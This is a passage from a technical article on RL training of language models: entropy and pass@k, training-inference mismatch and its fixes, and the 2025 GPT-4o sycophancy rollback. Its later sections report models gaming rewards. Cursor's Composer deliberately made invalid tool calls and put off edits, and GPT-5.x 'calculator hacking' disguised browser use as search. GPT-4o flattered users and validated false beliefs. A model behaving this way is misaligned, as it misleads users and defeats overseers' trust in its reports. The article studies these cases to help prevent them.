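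Some of this disorder may be noise. Yu and colleagues trained each model once, on one family of models, and on four of the five tests the scores move in steps of 2.5 or 3.3 points. But there is also a simple reason to expect it. For a single problem, the entropy over complete answers is exactly the sum of three parts:

- uncertainty about whether the answer will be right or wrong;
- the share of correct answers multiplied by the entropy among them;
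- the share of wrong answers multiplied by the entropy among them.

In this example, a problem has two correct answers and eight wrong ones, and the untrained model picks all ten equally often. The table compares the untrained model with two invented results of training. Model A gives both correct answers equally often, while model B gives only one of them.

| Model | Share correct | Right or wrong | Among correct answers | Among wrong answers | Total entropy |
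|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20% | 0.50 | 0.14 | 1.66 | 2.30 |
| A | 90% | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| B | 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.73 |

Model A is more accurate than model B and can produce a wider range of correct solutions, but its total entropy is lower. An engineer who tried to keep entropy high would therefore prefer model B, even though its remaining variety consists mostly of different mistakes.

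Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They calculated the average entropy per token, which training programs usually record, separately for correct and failed answers. Failed answers had higher entropy in all 12 trained models. This remained true when they compared answers to the same questions, although for the two GTPO models the difference could have been due to chance. A method that raises total entropy may therefore mostly preserve uncertainty in answers that fail.

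The covariance explanation correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between successive checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases. It explains how the policy becomes more certain, but does not show whether the model is losing mistakes or good alternatives.

### What to measure instead

Engineers can check whether a model is losing useful alternatives by measuring how many problems it solves in repeated attempts. Pass@64 is the probability that at least one of 64 answers to a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, its pass@64 on that problem is 96%, but if training cuts the success rate to 0.1%, pass@64 falls to 6%.

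The measure can fall even when ordinary accuracy rises. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, DAPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems from 36.0% to 77.2% when the model gave only its single most likely answer. But pass@64 fell from 94.8% to 92.6%, meaning that the model solved slightly fewer of the problems when given 64 attempts at each. With GTPO, pass@64 fell further, to 89.6%.

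A more direct measure counts the different correct methods a model still uses. Yu and colleagues grouped correct answers by their main solution strategy and computed exp(entropy) over the groups, which gives an effective number of methods. Four equally common methods count as 4. If one accounts for 70% of the answers and the others for 10% each, the effective number is about 2.6. For every trained model they could assess, this number was 0.1% to 16% lower than for its starting model.

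Models that kept more methods tended to have a higher pass@64, but this comparison covers only six models of one size and five of the other. Counting the methods also requires judgement. The answer checker checks only the final result, so Yu and colleagues used another model to decide whether the reasoning was valid, and had people audit the strategy groupings.

Engineers also need to monitor whether the model is still getting usable feedback. The share of groups with both right and wrong answers shows how many problems the model can still learn from. With dynamic sampling, engineers have to measure this share before filtering, because only mixed groups remain afterward. Answer length and the share of answers that reach a conclusion are also useful signals. The accuracy of Yu and colleagues' larger Clip-Cov model fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as its answers grew to the length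 limit and the share with a marked final answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%.

The training reward is a poor substitute for these measures. DAPO reports that the final training reward often had little correlation with accuracy on new problems. In some of Verma's failed runs, the number of search steps per question rose sharply about 15 updates before the reward fell, which left time to save the model and intervene.

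Measuring pass@64 on 500 problems requires generating 32,000 answers, so engineers can run the check only at intervals. Measuring entropy takes almost no extra work because the model already computes the probabilities. Entropy is still useful for detecting sudden changes, especially if engineers record it separately for correct and failed answers.

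## Training collapse in large language models

A model stops improving when its answers lose variety, but training can also collapse outright. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a GRPO run in which the reward rose for about 100 steps, dropped sharply and eventually turned negative. The average answer shrank from roughly 6,000 tokens to 2,000. One cause of such collapses is that the answers a model learns from almost never come from exactly the policy being updated.

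### Two programs with the same weights

Developers usually generate answers with one program and compute updates with another, because the two jobs need different software to run fast. The generator and the trainer hold the same weights but give slightly different probabilities for the same token, a problem known as training-inference mismatch. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example from a 4-bit number format, in which (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 makes 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) makes 2, because the format cannot represent 2.5. The generator writes one token at a time and the trainer processes a whole answer in parallel, so they may add the same numbers in different orders. Some developers also run the generator at lower precision to save time,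 which increases the mismatch.

Developers further widen the gap between the policy that generated the answers and the policy being trained when they split a large batch into several updates. Jin and colleagues generated 2,048 answers at a time and used up to 16 updates per batch. The model learned from each answer only once, but with 16 updates, the policy had already changed 15 times before the last one.

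In asynchronous training, the generator keeps generating answers while the trainer updates the weights. A long answer may begin under one version of the policy and end under another, then wait in a queue while the trainer makes more updates. An answer's staleness is the number of updates by which it lags behind the trainer.

### How small differences add up

Suppose the trainer gives every token of an answer a probability 0.1% higher than the generator does. The ratio between their probabilities for the whole answer is then 1.001 raised to the number of tokens, which is 2.7 for 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 for 10,000. Random errors do much less harm. If each token's error were equally likely to be 0.1% up or down, about two thirds of 10,000-token answers would have a ratio between 0.9 and 1.1.

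PPO and GRPO avoid extreme ratios by correcting each token only for its own ratio, which ignores changes in the other tokens' probabilities. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that the resulting gradient error grows at most in proportion to e^D − 1, where D is the sum of |log ratio| over the answer's tokens. If each token's probability differs by 0.1%, e^D − 1 is about 1.7 for a 1,000-token answer and 22,000 for a 10,000-token answer. This is a worst case because differences in opposite directions can cancel, but D adds their sizes.

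Marek and Ryabinin explain why some errors do not cancel. Suppose every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The trainer gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, but the generator samples one of them 51% of the time. In the two-action policy from the first section, the average gradient is then 0.51 − 0.50 = 0.01 instead of zero, so the trainer's probability for that token moves towards the generator's. When the generator receives the new weights, its bias raises the token's probability again and the trainer's rises in turn, a process Marek and Ryabinin call drift.

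Subtracting the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, reduces drift but doesn't remove it. The advantages in a group add up to zero, but the expected advantage partway through an answer is positive if the answer is going well and negative if it already contains a mistake. The update therefore pulls the trainer towards the generator after a good start and pushes it away after a mistake, even when the remaining tokens don't affect the reward.

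To test this explanation, Marek and Ryabinin slightly altered the generator's weights while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training was least stable with rewards of 0 and 1, and most stable when they subtracted the group mean. When the model learned from a fixed set of old answers instead, only rewards of 0 and 1 were stable. A fixed source of answers does not change with the trainer, so its errors cannot feed back.

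### Making the two programs agree

Higher numerical precision reduces the mismatch at its source. Marek and Ryabinin report that switching both programs from the BF16 number format to FP16 greatly reduces it. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 stores each number more precisely and covers a narrower range. Software that always adds numbers in the same order can remove rounding differences completely, but it takes a lot of engineering and uses the processors less efficiently. Neither remedy addresses staleness.

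Rounding matters most in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token only to the few with the highest scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. When two experts' scores are nearly equal, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the router picks. The trainer then computes the token's probability with different experts from those the generator used. The gradient goes only to the experts the trainer selected, so an expert that only the generator used gets no gradient from that token.

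Routing replay, a remedy from 2025, makes the trainer reuse the generator's choice of experts. Jin and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the generator at 8-bit precision. With 16 updates per batch, replay raised the model's best accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 53.4% to 61.0%. With four updates, it raised it from 62.2% to 69.9%, but with one update, it lowered it from 77.7% to 74.9%. Jin and colleagues object that replay withholds the gradient from experts that the current router would choose.

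Their alternative, router drift control, does not change the trainer's routing. It discards the 8% of answers on which the two programs differ most in their use of experts. It compares each expert's total use over a whole answer, so it can miss swaps that cancel out, such as when one token moves from expert A to expert B and another moves from B to A.

### Correcting the gradient

Truncated importance sampling (TIS) multiplies each token's gradient by the trainer's probability for that token divided by the generator's, up to a cap, which Jin and colleagues set at 2. TIS beat routing replay in all 12 of their comparisons without asynchronous generation. The cap prevents a few rare tokens from dominating the update, but it leaves some of the mismatch between trainer and generator uncorrected.

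Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), also from 2025, clips one ratio for each answer. This ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, which for an answer of n tokens is the nth root of the whole-answer ratio. If all 1,000 tokens of an answer have a ratio of 1.01, the whole-answer ratio is about 21,000, but GSPO's is 1.01. If one token has a ratio of 100 and the other 999 have a ratio of 1, GSPO's ratio is only 1.005. A single token that went to a different expert therefore has little influence on whether GSPO clips the answer. But GSPO can also leave an answer unclipped when one token's probability has changed drastically, much as TRPO's limit on the average KL divergence can allow a drastic change in one rare state.

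Li and colleagues try to avoid using ratios for most tokens. Their method accepts each token at random with a probability proportional to its ratio, then gives accepted tokens a weight of 1 and rejected tokens their usual ratio. They argue that this adds no bias because accepted tokens follow the new policy's distribution. But the method also keeps the rejected tokens, which do not follow that distribution. Suppose the old policy picks two tokens equally often and the new one picks them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The correct weights are 1.2 and 0.8, but the method's average weights are 1 and 0.93, so most of the correction is lost. Li and colleagues report consistent gains on mathematics and search tasks, which may come from less noisy gradients.

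Score centering, Marek and Ryabinin's method, subtracts the drift. For each token, the trainer calculates the average gradient that the generator's choices would produce if every token earned the same reward, and subtracts it (0.01 in the two-token example). The rest of the update depends only on which tokens led to more reward. An exact calculation requires the generator's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. For a batch of 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens each, these would take 20 terabytes, so the generator records only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens at each position. This adds less than 1% to the training time.

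Marek and Ryabinin trained the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics while making the generator less and less precise:

- With an 8-bit generator, even an uncorrected policy gradient stayed stable for 800 steps and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems.
- When they also cut the generator's memory of earlier tokens to 4 bits, the uncorrected version collapsed within 200 steps. Score centering reached 52% and TIS 51%.
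- With cruder 8-bit and 4-bit integer formats, score centering reached 30%, TIS 12% and every other method less than 5%.

Score centering therefore had a clear advantage only when the mismatch was extreme. Marek and Ryabinin use these settings as a substitute for much longer runs with a mild mismatch, assuming that drift builds up in the same way. They also tested staleness by updating the weights of a small model's generator only every 64 steps. In that test, score centering worked best when combined with TIS or a similar correction.

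### Limiting how much probability moves

These corrections change the direction of an update but do not limit its size. Clipping does limit it, but *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* argues that clipping ratios is a poor way to restrain a model with a very large vocabulary. The paper begins with a version of TRPO's bound for answers of at most T tokens without discounting:

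change in average reward ≥ G − 2ξT(T − 1)·D_max².

G is the predicted gain, ξ is the largest possible absolute reward, and D_max is the largest total variation between the old and new policies at any token. Another version replaces the penalty with 4ξ·D_sum, where D_sum is the total variation summed over an average answer.

The version of the bound with D_max can guarantee an improvement only if D_max is below 1/(T − 1), about 0.0001 for a 10,000-token answer, because G is at most 2ξT·D_max. The version with D_sum can never guarantee one, because G is at most 2ξ·D_sum, which is half the penalty. The bounds are a reason to limit total variation, but they do not justify the much larger limits of 0.15 and 0.2 used in the paper's experiments.

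The argument against clipping is stronger. The table shows two changes, with the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

| Token | Probability | Ratio | Outside the clipping range? | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.0001 → 0.01 | 100 | yes | 0.0099 |
| Common | 0.99 → 0.80 | 0.81 | no | 0.19 |

Clipping stops the rare token's probability from rising further but lets the common token's probability keep falling, even though the latter changes by 19 times as much. In a test on a 4-billion-parameter model, the tokens that GRPO clipped most often included digits, mathematical symbols and words that help structure an argument, such as "Wait" and "Since".

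The paper's alternative, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), also removes a token's gradient only when the policy has already moved in the direction the advantage favours, but it measures the movement by total variation or KL divergence. Comparing the full vocabulary would take too much memory, so DPPO groups all tokens other than the sampled one together. The total variation is then the change in the sampled token's probability. With a total variation limit of 0.15, DPPO lets the rare token in the table keep rising and stops the common one from falling further. A limit of 0.2, which most of the large experiments used, would let the common token fall a little more. The KL version, with its limit of 0.05, would stop the common token from falling further.

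This shortcut misses changes among the other tokens. In the three-action example from the section on PPO, the sampled action's probability stays at 0.5 while a quarter of the probability moves between the other two, so DPPO would measure no change. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens would detect this, but it performed about the same as the shortcut in the experiments.

To test stability, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods without a limit collapsed as the mismatch grew, despite a very low learning rate, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. Many training programs recompute the old probabilities with the trainer, so the limit doesn't detect the mismatch. DPPO collapsed when the researchers changed it to do the same.

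At most 0.5% of updates caused most of the damage. These updates lowered the probability of a token from a wrong answer by more than 0.5. Blocking only them stabilised a method that had no other limit on its updates, but blocking only falls of more than 0.8 did not. A wrong answer contains many sound tokens, and the paper suggests that penalising those to which the model assigns high probability damages the model's existing knowledge.

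The large experiments trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, in its base and finished versions, on about 13,000 mathematics problems. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit and reached higher scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. GRPO collapsed on the finished version. On the base version, DPPO without routing replay outperformed GRPO with replay, and adding replay improved DPPO further. The paper's training curves have no error margins, so it is unclear how much repeated runs would differ.

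DPPO protects less against drift. When Marek and Ryabinin added fixed random noise to the generator's weights, DPPO collapsed after about 160 steps at the lowest noise level and about 20 at the highest. One possible reason is that DPPO never blocks changes that bring the trainer closer to the generator, and after a good start, drift is a change of this kind.

More stable updates did not prevent reward hacking either. In another of the paper's experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model was trained against a learned reward model. With DPPO, the model's reward rose from 51 to 70 between steps 150 and 450, but its score on AlpacaEval, a separate test of answer quality, was lower at the later checkpoints.

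### When clipping never acts

In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the two uses of the probability ratio separately. The ratio scales each token's gradient to correct for old data, and it determines when clipping removes that gradient. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with two updates per batch on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Removing the scaling from GRPO hardly affected stability, but removing clipping made training unstable.

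Removing the scaling also did little harm to DAPO, GSPO and Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues tested removing only the clipping in just two methods, GRPO and Dr. GRPO. This barely affected Dr. GRPO, whose final reward after 300 steps was 0.73 instead of 0.74. They attribute this to Dr. GRPO's smaller updates. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 in GRPO but only 0.875 in Dr. GRPO. This agrees with the earlier evidence from simulated robots that small steps can do much of what clipping does.

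With one update per batch, every ratio in this setup equals 1 when the trainer computes the gradient, so clipping has no effect. GRPO improved at first but collapsed within 800 steps, after moving far from the starting model. In a longer run with a weak KL penalty, the reward still fell to zero at around step 900. With 8 or 16 updates per batch, GRPO stayed stable throughout those runs, which lasted 400 and 800 steps.

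Their remedy, likelihood-gated policy optimization (LGPO), ignores any answer whose tokens have an average probability above about 0.86. Changing a token's probability from p to p + δ requires a KL divergence of at least about

δ² / (2p(1 − p)),

so the same small change produces 25 times as much divergence at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. LGPO stayed stable with one update per batch. Discarding the same share of answers at random led to collapse within 100 steps. So did keeping the high-probability answers that had negative advantages, which fits the DPPO experiments, where a few large penalties on likely tokens caused most of the damage.

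LGPO ignored 24.7% of the training tokens on Countdown, compared with 1.6% for GSPO's clipping. Almost half of the tokens LGPO ignored had an advantage of zero, so the model would not have learned anything from them. On mathematics tests, LGPO scored about the same as GRPO. One pass through the training data took 2.85 hours instead of 3.37, because the trainer did not have to recompute old probabilities.

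Other experiments found that fresh data made training more stable. On all four of Jin and colleagues' tests, plain GRPO scored highest with one update per batch, though on one of them by only 0.1 points. Marek and Ryabinin's uncorrected run also made one update per batch, without clipping. Several differences could explain the conflict:

- Zhang and colleagues' collapses came late. Jin and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint, which would hide a later collapse.
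- Marek and Ryabinin did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, so their updates were smaller, as in Dr. GRPO.
- Zhang and colleagues' program recomputed the old probabilities with the trainer, which hides the mismatch. With the generator's probabilities, the ratios would differ slightly from 1 and clipping could sometimes act. They did not test this, so the mismatch may have contributed to the collapse.

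Using fresh data removes staleness, but the trainer still needs some limit on the size of each update.

### Testing the policy that users get

Users receive answers from the generator, so an update that improves only the trainer's version of the policy is of no use to them. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, split the generator's improvement from one update into two parts:

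(new trainer − old generator) + (new generator − new trainer),

where each term stands for that policy's average reward. For the part in the left-hand brackets, they use a TIS-style update. For the other, they copy the new weights to the generator, which answers a set of validation problems. If the trainer's version favours the better answers much more than the generator does, the gain has probably not carried over, and the program restores the previous weights.

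They trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with 8-bit generation. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.4 |
| TIS-style update only | 65.4 |
| Validation test only | 62.8 |
| Both | 66.7 |

Only the combined method both improved accuracy and stayed stable until the end of training. The test alone prevented collapse but could not improve the updates themselves. Training stayed stable when the test rejected 53.5% of updates but collapsed when 67.0% were rejected at random over the same period, so the test did not work merely by allowing fewer updates.

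The procedure resembles Thomas and colleagues' statistical tests on logged data, but it does not control the error rate. It also compares two versions of the new policy with each other rather than with the old policy, so it can accept an update that makes both versions worse. Generating validation answers after every update adds computing time.

### Accuracy and speed

Jin and colleagues measured the effect of making more updates from each batch. The table shows the best accuracy they obtained on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Every batch had the same number of answers.

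| Updates per batch | GRPO | With TIS | With TIS and router drift control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7 / 65.2 | 80.0 / 71.3 | 78.5 / 72.4 |
| 4 | 62.2 / 50.8 | 70.6 / 60.3 | 71.5 / 62.5 |
| 16 | 53.4 / 40.0 | 70.6 / 62.9 | 77.0 / 67.2 |

Raising the number of updates per batch from 4 to 16 lowered plain GRPO's accuracy by 9 to 11 points. With TIS, accuracy stayed level or rose slightly, and with both corrections it rose by about 5 points. TIS helped even with one update per batch, so the mismatch was harmful even without staleness. On a set of logic puzzles, however, plain GRPO improved from 46.3% to 61.1% between 4 and 16 updates. With 16 updates, each update also used only 128 answers, so noisier gradients may explain part of the difference.

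Zhang and colleagues saw a milder drop in performance on Countdown. GRPO's final reward was 0.72 with 8 updates per batch and 0.66 with 16, while LGPO's was 0.76 with both.

Asynchronous generation saves more time because the trainer no longer waits for the slowest answer in every batch. But Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* that early learning slowed as they let the trainer use older answers, especially when answers could be eight updates old. Much of this staleness was avoidable. It built up when the generator worked faster than the trainer, because finished answers waited in a queue and aged by one update each time the trainer changed the weights.

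The PACE method discards the surplus answers. If 150 answers are waiting and the target is 100, it aims to reject a third of them, starting with the stalest. Ranking answers by age alone could remove too many long answers to hard problems, because these take longest to write. PACE therefore gives less weight to the time spent writing an answer if the newer policy still assigns similar probabilities to its earlier part. On six mathematics tests, PACE's average accuracy was 18.7% higher than that of unfiltered asynchronous training after the same amount of time. It matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time, even though it discarded finished answers.

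## The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

An update can pass its developer's tests and please the users who try it, yet still make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the update made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them when it should have corrected them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release.

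### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first explained the problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail.

OpenAI trains each update with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Its teams test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

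OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.25 higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.15, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, so training starts to favour flattery.

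Neither account gives the real weights or reports an experiment that removed the changes one by one, so this explanation is OpenAI's judgement rather than a measured result. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, similarly reports that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

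### Good scores and doubtful testers

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, comparing ratings and usage from a small number of users given the new model with those from other users. The results suggested that people liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

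The only warning came from expert testers who talked to the model at length before release, some of whom thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if that discussion was never recorded as a formal test result.

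OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company had instructed the model to avoid it in its published guidelines. A few testers were uneasy about the update, but OpenAI released it because the test results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that such behaviour could affect mental health and encourage emotional over-reliance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

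By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. The change took effect quickly because it required no retraining, but OpenAI later noted that system prompts influence a model less than further training does. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

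### Why a smaller update would not have caught it

OpenAI does not mention any limit on the size of the update in its accounts, so the effect of a tighter limit can only be inferred. Theory suggests that it would have reduced the sycophancy but not prevented it, because the wrong answers earned higher rewards.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed training with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. They proved that if a reward model tends to score agreement with a user's false belief above correction, even very weak optimisation makes the model more sycophantic. For example, if the starting model agrees with a false belief in 20% of its answers, and agreeing always earns 0.5 more reward than correcting, the best policy at a penalty weight of β = 0.1 agrees in 97% of its answers. Raising β to 1 reduces the share to 29%, and raising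 it to 10 reduces it to 20.8%, but no value of β brings it below 20%.

A limit on each update has even less effect on the final result. Under a KL limit of 0.01 per update, the same model could go from agreeing 20% of the time to 90% in 12 updates. Smaller steps might also have made the change harder to notice, since testers comparing successive versions would have seen little difference.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the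 number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. These were not OpenAI's reward models, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not prove that it caused the GPT-4o problem.

Requiring statistical confidence before each update, as the tests on logged data do, would not have helped if the test had measured user approval. The A/B test already showed that users approved of the update, and more data would only have made OpenAI more certain that they did.

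### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, λ = 0.5 cancels the advantage of agreeing, and the share of agreeing answers stays at 20% for any β. They prove that this correction gives the policy closest to the one ordinary training would produce, among policies no more sycophantic than the starting model. They did not test the penalty in training. Applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, but agreement is often only implied, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

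When OpenAI trained GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On an offline test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These live results are more convincing than the offline test, because OpenAI had trained the model to lower a sycophancy score.

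### A model updated several times a day

In about a year, OpenAI had released five major updates focused on GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. The company behind Cursor, a code editor, updates some of its models several times a day. One of them, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, illustrates Cursor Tab's training with a simple reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, showing it earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 25%. The model therefore learns when to show nothing as well as what to suggest. The actual reward is more complicated.

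Cursor releases new versions often to keep its training data on-policy. Releasing a version and collecting users' responses for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and dismissed fewer.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version for significant regressions before releasing it. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied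 follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Fresh data did not prevent reward hacking, and Jackson and colleagues report two cases:

- Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. If success earned 1 and failure −1, for instance, a task with a 20% chance of success would earn −0.6 on average, while a discarded example would cost nothing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.
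- Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the falling number of edits through monitoring and changed the reward.

As with GPT-4o, a trust region would probably have caught neither problem. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training at least makes cheating easier to detect, because real users complain when the model fails them, whereas in a simulation a cheating model gets a higher score. That argument is convincing for code, which either works or doesn't, but less so for conversation, because the GPT-4o trial users liked the sycophantic version, and users who enjoy flattery may not report it as a fault.

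Besides fixing the reward after discovering each hack, developers can use inoculation prompting, which means adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. The aim is for the model to learn to behave that way only when asked. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published research on this method in 2025. Choosing an effective instruction in advance can be difficult, and in some cases longer training weakened the effect.

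### Testing behaviour before release

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback.

A prepared test covers only problems that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a broader check. The company takes recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. It then uses automated graders to find known and new kinds of misbehaviour in the replacements and estimate how common each will be after release.

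Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared these forecasts with what happened. The simulation correctly predicted an increase or decrease for 12 of the 13 types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, built from difficult prompts, got 7 of the 13 right. The researchers also found retrospectively that the method would have detected "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before release. In this form of reward hacking, the model used a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search.

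For GPT-5.4, however, the method predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. The method also cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Because it replays old conversations, it does not show how people will respond to the new model over weeks of use.

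Detecting a problem in testing does not always prevent a release. In August 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default models and published behaviour tests of them in *GPT-5.6* (2026). In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of one new model's messages complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the new model anyway because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses, and said it would keep monitoring. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult and do not represent typical use. Still, in 2025 the company had committed to blocking releases based on such indirect evidence even when A/B tests looked good.

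### Staged release and rollback

A trust region limits how much damage one badly estimated update can do to a policy. Releasing a model to a small share of users first limits how many people a harmful update can reach, whatever the cause of the harm. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a release to 1% of them would have reached about 5 million people.

A small release can still miss rare problems. A developer needs about 300,000 conversations, and a way to recognise the behaviour in them, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. OpenAI's A/B test was a staged release, and it failed to catch the problem because the company was measuring approval and usage rather than sycophancy.

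Rollback, or restoring an earlier version, limits how long the harm lasts. It works best when developers can tell which update caused the problem. OpenAI took about two days after the full release to recognise the problem. Cursor could release nine new versions of Composer in that time, so a problem that took as long to notice would be harder to trace to one version.

Rolling back also helps only if the earlier version is better. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was among those that chief executive Sam Altman described as too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026, TechCrunch) reports that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI removed it from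 ChatGPT in February 2026.
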